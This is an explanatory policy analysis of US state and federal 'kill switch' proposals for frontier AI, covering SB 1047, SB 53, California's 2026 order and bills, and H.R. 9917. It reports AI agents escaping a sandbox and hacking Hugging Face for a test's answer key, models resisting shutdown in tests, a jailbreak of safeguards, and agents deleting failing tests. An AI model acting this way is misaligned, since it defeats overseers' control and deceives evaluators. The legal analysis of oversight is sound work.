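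### The objection from open-weight developers

Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, was among the bill's main opponents. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

Part of the worry about SB 1047 concerned its shutdown requirement. As introduced, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives on computers in the custody or control of "a person", without specifying which person. Read broadly, this required a developer to be able to stop the model on everyone's computers, which no open-weight developer could do. Wiener's amendments limited the definition to copies "controlled by a developer".

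In August 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if somebody could switch it off at any time. By then the bill had been amended and no longer required developers to be able to shut down downloaded copies. A start-up using a developer's hosted service could lose access, but hosted services could already cut off their customers.

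Open-weight developers had a better objection to another part of the bill, which required developers to take reasonable care that their models and any derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. If a stranger did this for $50,000 and then used the model in an attack, the original developer might have had to show that it had taken reasonable care before publishing the weights.

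The August amendments answered this only in part. Someone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used enough computing power would become the developer of a new covered model, with its own duties. Otherwise, the altered copy remained a derivative of the original. Legislators were probably right to put some responsibility on the original developer, because only that developer can decide whether to publish the weights. But this gave cautious companies a reason to keep their strongest models closed, and Meta could reasonably complain about that.

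### The governor's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because of concerns about which models it covered (Foley 2024). He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of where a system was used and, in a phrase R Street quotes, applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model.

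The message does not criticise the shutdown duty or mention open-weight models. Newsom's second point is a fairly weak objection to an off switch, because a developer cannot know before training whether customers will use a model to write poetry or run a substation, and being able to stop it is useful in either case.

The point about size is stronger, since a cheap model that is good at designing viruses could do more damage than an expensive one that is good at conversation. But the cost threshold also kept the bill from applying to students, small companies and people with a computer at home. A law that covered dangerous small models would have to apply to many more people, and some of those models would be running locally. Newsom did not say how to regulate such models, and the next law he signed on the subject again relied on size.

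### What SB 53 requires instead

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It mostly requires companies to disclose information. It does not require a developer to be able to shut a model down, and it gives no official the power to order a shutdown.

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It places the strictest requirements on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law also creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil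 penalties, according to the Governor of California (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

A shutdown duty can still arise indirectly, because a large frontier developer must publish its framework and comply with it. If a company's framework promised that engineers could stop any model within an hour, and they could not, the attorney general could sue the company. The attorney general could not sue on this ground if the framework promised nothing about shutdown, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

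New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, also requires safety plans and incident reports but no means of shutting a model down.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that left its test environment and broke into another company's computers might fit neither description.

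### The September 2026 executive order

Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that in 2026, most famously in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, Kuang (2026) attributes the governor's change of mind to public alarm over such incidents. Kuang also mentions a researcher's widely reported resignation from Anthropic and an appeal by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down.

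Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to do three things:

- by 16 November 2026, recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, after consulting Cal OES and national experts;
- by 1 May 2027, publish the criteria and application procedures for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI systems for safety risks;
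- by 1 December 2027, carry out a further statutory task, apparently setting up the state's new register of AI auditors.

The order required the agency to advise on four possible changes, including a kill switch requirement for frontier models. The agency had to consider the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of this requirement, with an independent verification organisation checking regularly that the switch works. The other three changes are placing such organisations inside the largest developers' labs, having them verify the documents that companies already file, and widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include more cases of lost control.

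The order instructs state agencies and does not bind any company. Its last paragraph disclaims any intention to create enforceable rights. Some of the coverage made it sound stronger. In the summary above Kuang's article, the governor orders agencies "to develop safety regulations", but the article itself correctly describes recommendations. An agency's recommendation cannot impose a kill switch requirement, so the legislature would have to pass a law.

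The order also does not explain what a kill switch is. It could mean SB 1047's full shutdown, which covered only the copies a developer controlled, or something broader. The order limits its proposal for inspectors in the labs to "large frontier developers", but its kill switch proposal applies to "frontier models" regardless of who develops them. Read literally, the proposal would cover even a university that managed to train a model of that size. These ambiguities matter little in an order that only asks for advice, but whoever drafts a bill will have to define the kill switch and decide which developers need one.

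The requirement that someone verify the shutdown mechanism is new. Under SB 1047, a developer could have built one and discovered only during an emergency that it didn't work. A verifier could pick one cluster without warning, time how long staff take to stop the model there, and check that no copy has started again elsewhere. Testing a full shutdown of a service with hundreds of millions of users would be much harder, because the test would cause an outage. Verification also has to wait, because no organisation can apply to be a verifier until the state publishes its criteria, due in May 2027.

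Five days after signing the order, Newsom named four advisers (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*):

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter product leader and the first White House chief digital officer;
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and on legal and technical systems for governing AI;
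- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

The four know a good deal about governing technology, but none of them operates the computers that frontier models run on. The governor's office said they would also talk to technical safety researchers. Goldman said one of the hardest questions they faced was whether anyone can reliably shut down a model.

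### The November recommendations

The governor's office released the agency's response to the order on 18 November. The agency recommended that companies have verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The second recommendation went beyond the order, which had mentioned only the switch.

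They also propose a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A kill switch stops a model that is already doing harm, while the cap would slow the creation of one that people might be unable to stop.

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, says the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The power would then be a backstop, and engineers who understand the system would still make the first decision. A company that tries to contain a model and fails would be a harder case, because it has not refused.

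Officials can order a company to stop a model only if they know it has gone wrong. The recommendations would require companies to report critical incidents, such as an agent escaping its controls, within 48 hours of discovery instead of 15 days. SB 53 already requires a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, but a large theft of data might not pose such a danger. Software can attack thousands of computers overnight, so even with a 48-hour deadline, the company's own readiness would probably matter more than the state's power to order a shutdown.

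The recommendations also address auditors' independence from the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies and have the power to revoke the licence of an auditor that is no longer independent. Independence matters when auditing a kill switch because the company would clearly want a favourable report, which outsiders could not easily check.

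Newsom's term ends in early January 2027, so any law will depend on Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. He has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

### The bills of December 2026

Newsom had suggested a special legislative session in September. Legislators instead introduced their bills on 7 December, the first day of the regular 2027–28 session. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is about the pace of development. A companion bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 (the ASSURE Act), contains the power to shut a model down.

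Under AB 1, developers would have to assess and address severe threats before they used a model internally or released it, and evaluators assigned by the state would oversee the largest ones. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Cal OES could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. The article does not mention the condition that a company must first have refused to act. If the bill has no such condition, it would give officials more power than the November recommendations proposed.

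Becker's bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. Cal OES could then limit the computing a company devotes to frontier research and development, require it to spend a minimum share on reducing risks, and delay or limit its internal use of models that automate AI research.

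Suppose a company reports that 60 per cent of its computing went to research and development, 35 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to reducing risks. Cal OES might order it to use no more than 40 per cent for research and development and at least 10 per cent for reducing risks until its safety testing caught up. The model its customers use would keep running. The bill's nearest equivalent to a shutdown is the power over internal use, which could stop a company from using a new model to design the next one.

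People would argue over the categories, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and a better product. A company could therefore relabel a good deal of ordinary work as safety research to reach its 10 per cent. A fixed minimum might also reward a company for using computing on safety research without achieving much. The monthly reports may prove more useful than the limits, because outsiders currently know little about how much of their computing AI companies use to develop stronger models.

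Under Becker's bill, Cal OES would have to make findings and review less burdensome options before it imposed any limit, Data Governance Signal reports. This review somewhat resembles the search for less restrictive means under Montana's Act, but the agency would conduct it itself, and a company that disagreed would have no general right to compute to rely on.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Must a company be able to shut down its model? | Who could order a shutdown? |
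|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, for training and copies it controls | No official, though a court could grant an injunction |
| SB 53 | Law | No, unless its own framework promises it | No one |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | In force, binds state agencies only | No; asks whether the law should require it | No one |
| November 2026 recommendations | Advice to the governor | Yes, with outside verification | The state, in an emergency |
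| AB 1 | Introduced | Newsweek mentions no separate duty | Cal OES, which could suspend training, use or release |
| SB 27 | Introduced | No | No one, but Cal OES could limit computing and internal use |

Neither bill is likely to bind anyone soon. A California law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028 unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to make it take effect immediately. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsors both bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, in which case the ordinary timetable would be too slow. Congress could also block parts of the bills by passing the Great American AI Act, a draft law that would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

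Becker's bill does not apply to individuals' computers. If it keeps SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, its duties will apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a frontier model. The revenue condition protects hobbyists more reliably than the computing condition, because SB 53 counts the computing used in a model's original training as well as in later changes. Someone who downloaded a very large open-weight model and fine-tuned it on a home server could therefore arguably be a frontier developer, but would not have the revenue to be a large one.

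People who run AI locally could still have to wait longer for a new model if Cal OES slowed the company that publishes its weights. An order under AB 1 to suspend a model's release could keep the weights from being published at all, but if it came a day after publication, thousands of people might already have the file.

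## The federal AI Kill Switch Act

Congress is considering a national version of the shutdown duty and emergency order power that California's advisers recommended in November. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as addressing problems caused by two events that summer: the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The bill as written might not have applied to either event.

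### Which companies and models the bill covers

In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, "covered technology" means an AI system whose computing cost is above $100 million at US cloud prices. Using 20,000 advanced chips for 90 days would cost about $108 million at $2.50 per chip per hour, but about $86 million at $2, which is below the threshold. The Secretary of Homeland Security determines the market price, but the bill does not specify whether to use the price at the time of development or today's price, so a model could drop out of coverage as computing gets cheaper. It is also unclear whether the total includes failed experiments or only the final training run.

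A company that sells access to such a system is a "covered entity" only if it also meets the $500 million revenue threshold, which includes its affiliates' revenue. Because the threshold is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, the bill would be late to cover new companies that grow quickly. Suppose a start-up releases its first model in March 2027 and earns $2 billion from it by December. It earned nothing in 2026, so the bill would not cover it until January 2028, when it may already have replaced that model with a stronger one.

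An established company probably could not escape this way. Once one model makes it a covered entity, it must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and whether a model is covered technology depends only on what the computing cost. The duty seems to extend to the company's newest models, including unreleased ones. Broadband Breakfast describes the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others, but in the text that condition determines only which companies are covered, not which of their models.

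The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. Tom's Hardware reports that it would do this through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect computer networks. The agency would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the models can do, especially in hacking and weapons development, and how companies release their weights. The bill does not limit how far the department can change the thresholds, so it could lower $500 million to $50 million, but it could not remove the exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use.

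### What a company must be able to do

The department would also have 90 days to write the rule that creates the shutdown duty, so the duty would not apply as soon as the bill became law. That is a short deadline, since federal agencies often take more than a year to propose a rule, collect comments and finish it. The department's voluntary standards for shutting a model down would be due within 180 days of enactment, so companies might have to build the mechanism before the government had published any advice on how to do it.

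A company must be able to shut a model down, end users' access, and stop inference. Ending access does not necessarily stop inference, because even if a company blocked every login, thousands of AI agents could still be carrying out tasks they had started earlier.

The provision on accounts requires a company to be able to suspend an account that it "or the Secretary" identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident, a violation of law or a breach of the terms of service. This requires only the technical means, but an emergency order can include any action that companies must be able to take, so after an incident the Secretary could direct a company to cut off named customers. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent the Secretary from using it against an unrelated customer who had only broken the terms of service.

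The bill also describes steps short of a shutdown, under the name "graduated deployment-corrections framework". A company could:

- slow the model down, or limit its computing or the number of people using it;
- disable one capability, such as running code;
- suspend the model;
- move work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

If an agent began deleting customers' files, for example, its developer could remove its access to files and still let people ask the model questions. A hospital using the model to schedule nurses could go back to last month's version if that version lacked the fault. These steps matter because a company will hesitate to use a switch that disconnects every customer at once.

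The sponsors' press release overstates this part of the bill by listing the ability to throttle a model as a requirement. The text only instructs the department to "consider" requiring it. When it writes the rule, the department must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat that instruction. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which concerns the danger from the AI and not the damage from switching it off. A sensible Secretary would weigh both, but the bill does not require the Secretary to consider that damage before issuing an order.

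The Act also does not specify how quickly a shutdown must happen. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an alert is genuine, and that it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. An agent that sends ten requests a second could send 18,000 in those 30 minutes. An automatic system would be faster but would also act on false alarms, some of which could interrupt a service that millions of people use.

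A switch can also fail. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. A shutdown command sent through those servers would be useless, though staff could still cut the power or disconnect the network. The department could require companies to have a separate way to shut the AI down, such as these. But the bill does not require companies to test their switches regularly, whereas California's advisers want outsiders to verify them. Federal inspectors would have to check whether a shutdown had worked only after one was ordered.

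### When the government could order a shutdown

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- conduct that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
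- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

AI models have already interfered with attempts to shut them down in controlled tests.

Only the item on deaths and economic damage requires any harm. A model that hid one action from its monitor would count as an incident, even if the action did no damage. The government can act only after an incident has happened, so a credible risk alone is not enough. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, describes it differently in the press release, as letting government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

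The loss-of-control item is especially broad. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a faulty program and the agent deletes the tests that reveal the fault, it has arguably pursued an unintended goal, which is to pass the tests without fixing the program. If every such case counted, companies would have to report each one within 15 days of discovering it, and the serious reports would be hard to find among the many others. A court might read the item more narrowly, because the bill's examples are more serious. They include a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights or disobeys instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure.

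The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto an order. The company gets no hearing before the order, and no judge has to approve it. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users about how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. Because the company must keep the weights, a shutdown does not delete the model, and investigators can study what went wrong. The department must then verify that the company has complied and report to Congress.

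A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the petition as denied. The company also has 60 days after the order is issued to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill does not state whether the order stays in force during the court case, so the company could ask the judges to suspend it.

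An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no standard for lifting one. A company that had repaired its model might want to resume service in the fourth month, after the deadline for going to court. The Secretary could agree, but the bill does not require the Secretary to answer the company's request.

### An order with dates and sums

Suppose the bill becomes law on 2 January 2027, and the department finishes its rule on time. A company has spent $120 million on computing to develop a model and earned $900 million from it in 2026. On 1 October 2027, a shipping firm tells one of the company's agents to stop rerouting containers. The agent disables the stop command and continues. The company finds out the same day, and the shipping firm calls the department.

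The Secretary could order a full shutdown, but only the model's agents have caused trouble. A proportionate order would suspend the agents and leave the question-answering service running for its millions of users.

| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 2 April 2027 | The department's shutdown rule is due |
| 1 October | The agent interferes with the stop command; the company learns of it |
| 4 October, noon | The Secretary orders the company to suspend its agents |
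| 6 October, noon | The company petitions at the last permitted moment |
| 11 October | The Secretary's answer is due; silence counts as a refusal |
| 16 October | The company's incident report is due |
| 3 December | Last day to ask the D.C. Circuit for review |

If agents bring in 40 per cent of the model's revenue, obeying the order costs the company about $1 million a day, while disobeying it could cost $20 million a day. If the company ignored the order until the Secretary refused its petition, then complied on 12 October, it would have been in violation for eight days and could owe $160 million. It would lose less by obeying and contesting the order later, although by 3 December it would have lost about $60 million. The bill offers no compensation if the judges then find the order unjustified.

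The fine might not deter a much larger company. If a model earned $30 billion a year, a full shutdown would cost about $82 million a day, roughly four times the maximum fine. But the department could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that defied a court order would risk punishment for contempt.

Other violations carry a maximum fine of $2 million a day. A company that discovered it could not stop inference and needed 45 days to fix this could owe $90 million. A company would owe nothing for a trivial violation or technical defect that it corrected within 30 days of discovery. Before imposing any fine, the Secretary must hold a hearing and consider the company's good faith, so the actual fines could be much lower.

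### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would count

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. The agents were in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers that was supposed to have no internet access. Lieu (2026) recounts in *AI is already too powerful* that they got out, carried out tens of thousands of actions and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Lieu thinks they wanted the answer key to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a somewhat different account. It found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

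Hugging Face reported the breach first. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger unreleased one had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later.

The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because companies should look for dangerous behaviour, and they would look less hard if each discovery could lead to a shutdown order.

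OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the whole break-in because the agents were taking a test and everything they did followed from it. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. Hugging Face's servers were not a simulation, and OpenAI did not control them. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could claim that a test need not stay in a controlled environment to qualify.

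The better reading is that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached the internet. The word "other" suggests that the excluded testing must resemble red-teaming, which takes place under controlled conditions. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and the law can protect honest testing without ignoring a real break-in. The break-in would then qualify as a loss of control. OpenAI had prompted the models to hack, but it had not intended them to hack another company, and they had escaped a safety restriction without permission.

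Broadband Breakfast also raises the problem that OpenAI had not released one of the models. This matters less if the duty applies to all of a covered company's expensive models, as the text suggests. OpenAI earned far more than $500 million in 2025 from earlier models, though its lawyers could argue that this revenue does not count.

The bill's wording probably had little to do with the break-in, since the sponsors' copy has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. As the bill stands, a company in OpenAI's position could decide that it had nothing to report, and the Secretary might have to win a court case over the meaning of "testing". The sponsors could remove this doubt by limiting the exclusion to tests that stay inside a controlled environment.

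Moran has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to report security breaches and safety incidents, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Such reports could alert the government to a similar break-in, but the act would not necessarily let anyone order a shutdown.

### How the government stopped two Anthropic models in June

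The federal government had already stopped two leading models without a kill switch law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The dispute was about whether the government had good reason to make the company shut its models down, not whether the company could do it.

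The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it probably relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. The department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first asking for public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to a model.

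The rules fit a hosted model poorly. Model weights are technology that someone could export, but a customer who types a question never receives them. The department could argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. That argument would more easily justify blocking dangerous answers than blocking every foreign user. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House had passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

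The facts were also in dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

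Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the order achieved little because similar abilities were available elsewhere. In a simulated attack by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but the results suggest that stopping one company's models would not have removed the danger.

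The government restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the letter, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Under the Kill Switch Act's timetable, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to petition, and the government would have had until 19 June to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. Anthropic could also have sought review in the D.C. Circuit. Export control law offers less protection, because Congress has exempted most decisions under it from the ordinary court review of agency action.

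But the Act would probably not have authorised the June order. A method for getting past a model's safeguards is not one of the four kinds of incident. No one had died or suffered $100 million in losses, and the model had not resisted shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors. The government could argue that a model that helps with a cyberattack is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the known example came from a partner's demonstration, which Anthropic could call structured testing. The Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, because the bill does not limit export controls.

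### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Their article, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, appeared in Lawfare in October, after a summer of incidents. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults considered AI's destroying humanity at least a moderate risk. Public concern makes Congress more likely to act, but it does not resolve the three questions they raise.

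The bill's clearest provision is that only the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, can issue an order. It is less clear why anyone should trust the Secretary with that decision. The President can dismiss the Secretary at will, along with both officials the Secretary must consult. In June, the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court. An official with a grudge could also use the new power, provided there had been an incident.

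Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that government should be able to block a dangerous model. But he wanted outside experts to assess the danger, and he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The bill requires a report to Congress and allows court review, which would discourage the worst abuses, but it does not require an outside assessment. Non-public information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might be unable to judge whether an order was fair.

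The bill never defines "shut down", so it is much less certain what an order would shut off. California's SB 1047, by contrast, specified training and every copy under the developer's control. If a developer sold a model through its own app and two cloud companies also hosted it, a federal order to the developer would stop the app but would not bind the cloud companies. The Secretary would need to send each of them an order as well. A cloud company that earned only $200 million a year from the model would not be a covered entity, so its customers could continue using the model.

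The bill lists the incidents that would justify a shutdown and requires the Secretary to act proportionately, which is more than the Commerce Department's letter offered. But the loss-of-control item is so broad that the Secretary could probably find a qualifying incident at any large AI company. Most of the protection would then come from the proportionality requirement, and judges often defer to officials on how serious a national security threat is.

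Supporters argued for the bill when it appeared in July. Lieu said it would give the government "clear authority and process", which fairly answers what happened in June, at least on process. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out that no law guarantees companies can stop their most powerful models. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared the switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster, and predicted that companies with reliable controls would win more customers.

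Steinhauser's and Beall's arguments support the duty to build a switch more strongly than the power to order its use. A driver decides when to brake, but this bill would let an official make that decision for the company. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI down, but that result doesn't address who should control the switch.

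An official should still have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency, because a company may lose tens of millions of dollars a day by stopping its model, while most of the harm from continuing falls on other people. The sponsors could answer much of the criticism by defining "shutdown", narrowing the loss-of-control item, and making each order expire after perhaps 30 days unless the Secretary renewed it with published reasons.

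### The bill's prospects

H.R. 9917 lapses unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that it "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. Both chambers would have to pass the bill within a month, and it has not yet left its first committee.

If the bill lapses, Lieu can reintroduce it from a stronger position. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that he becomes chair of the House Democratic Caucus when the new Congress convenes, and that he expects Democratic control of the House to bring more hearings and votes on AI. He also plans to release a separate bill on safety testing and disclosure before the end of the year. The Kill Switch Act has no clause overriding state shutdown laws.

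At an event in Washington on 1 December, Lieu said that Congress should set broad standards and leave the details to agencies, because specific requirements may need revisiting as technology changes. This helps explain why the Kill Switch Act lets the department rewrite its thresholds every year. But the department could not use that power to change the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could rewrite the exclusion for structured testing.

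## A model running at home: what protects it and what a shutdown order can reach

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would make a large company stop a model on the machines it controls. It would not directly affect a copy on someone else's computer. Suppose a schoolteacher in Tucson, Arizona, downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a gaming PC at home so that pupils' essays never leave the house. Whether anyone else could switch that model off depends partly on its size.

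### What fits on a home computer

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the computer's memory. They take up roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use 2 bytes. Rounding each number to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts the memory needed to a quarter and usually makes the model slightly worse.

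The teacher's graphics card has 16 gigabytes of memory. It can hold gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 21 billion parameters that OpenAI published in August 2025. The parameters would take up 42 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, far too much for the card, but only 10.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. The actual file is nearly 14 gigabytes because OpenAI stored some parts more precisely, but it still fits.

The strongest open-weight models are much too large for the teacher's PC. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Each parameter realistically takes up half a byte, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of an earlier model, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists as having 4-bit weights. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American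 open-weight model, is smaller, at about 1.1 trillion parameters, but still much too large.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 2 bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | 16-gigabyte cards needed for the smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 42 GB | 10.5 GB | 1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB | 35 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 88 |

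Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word. This saves arithmetic but not much memory, because the next token may need different parameters. The teacher could keep the parameters on a large disk and read in the ones needed for each token. This could be up to 52 gigabytes per token, which would take about seven seconds on a disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second. An answer of 300 tokens could take more than half an hour.

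Renting a server is a more practical way to run a private copy of Kimi. A server with eight data-centre chips of 288 gigabytes each has enough memory. Buying one would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a renter pays by the hour. The open-weight models closest to the leading closed ones will therefore run mostly in data centres, where someone other than the user can cut the power.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates how far each open-weight model trails closed models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

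The real gap may be larger, because companies may have had stronger models in private, as Raschka points out. It is certainly larger for the teacher, because Kimi was the best open-weight model on this index and anything that fits on a 16-gigabyte card is further behind. Small models can still be very useful. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

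### What Arizona's law protects

Arizona gives the teacher's PC unusually firm protection, but only against local government. The governor signed House Bill 2342 on 18 April 2025, two days after Montana's Act became law. An older statute already stopped local governments from interfering with people who ran blockchain nodes (computers that help check and record cryptocurrency transactions) at home. The new law extended that protection to computing in general. It passed the House 39–19 and the Senate 17–12, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2342*. MultiState thinks the bill was aimed more at cryptocurrency miners than at AI users, but the text covers both.

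Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2342* (2025) forbids cities, towns and counties to "prohibit or otherwise restrict" an individual from lawfully using computational power in a residence. Its definition of computational power includes artificial intelligence, scientific research and cloud computing. Unlike Montana's Act, the law has no exception for a compelling government interest. If Tucson banned home computers that drew more than 1,000 watts at night, the ban would be invalid even if the city proved it was necessary.

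The word "individual" probably leaves out companies, even one run from a house. "In a residence" leaves out offices and data centres. The provision may protect a person at home who uses a rented server, since the definition includes cloud computing, but it would not stop a city from restricting the building where the server is.

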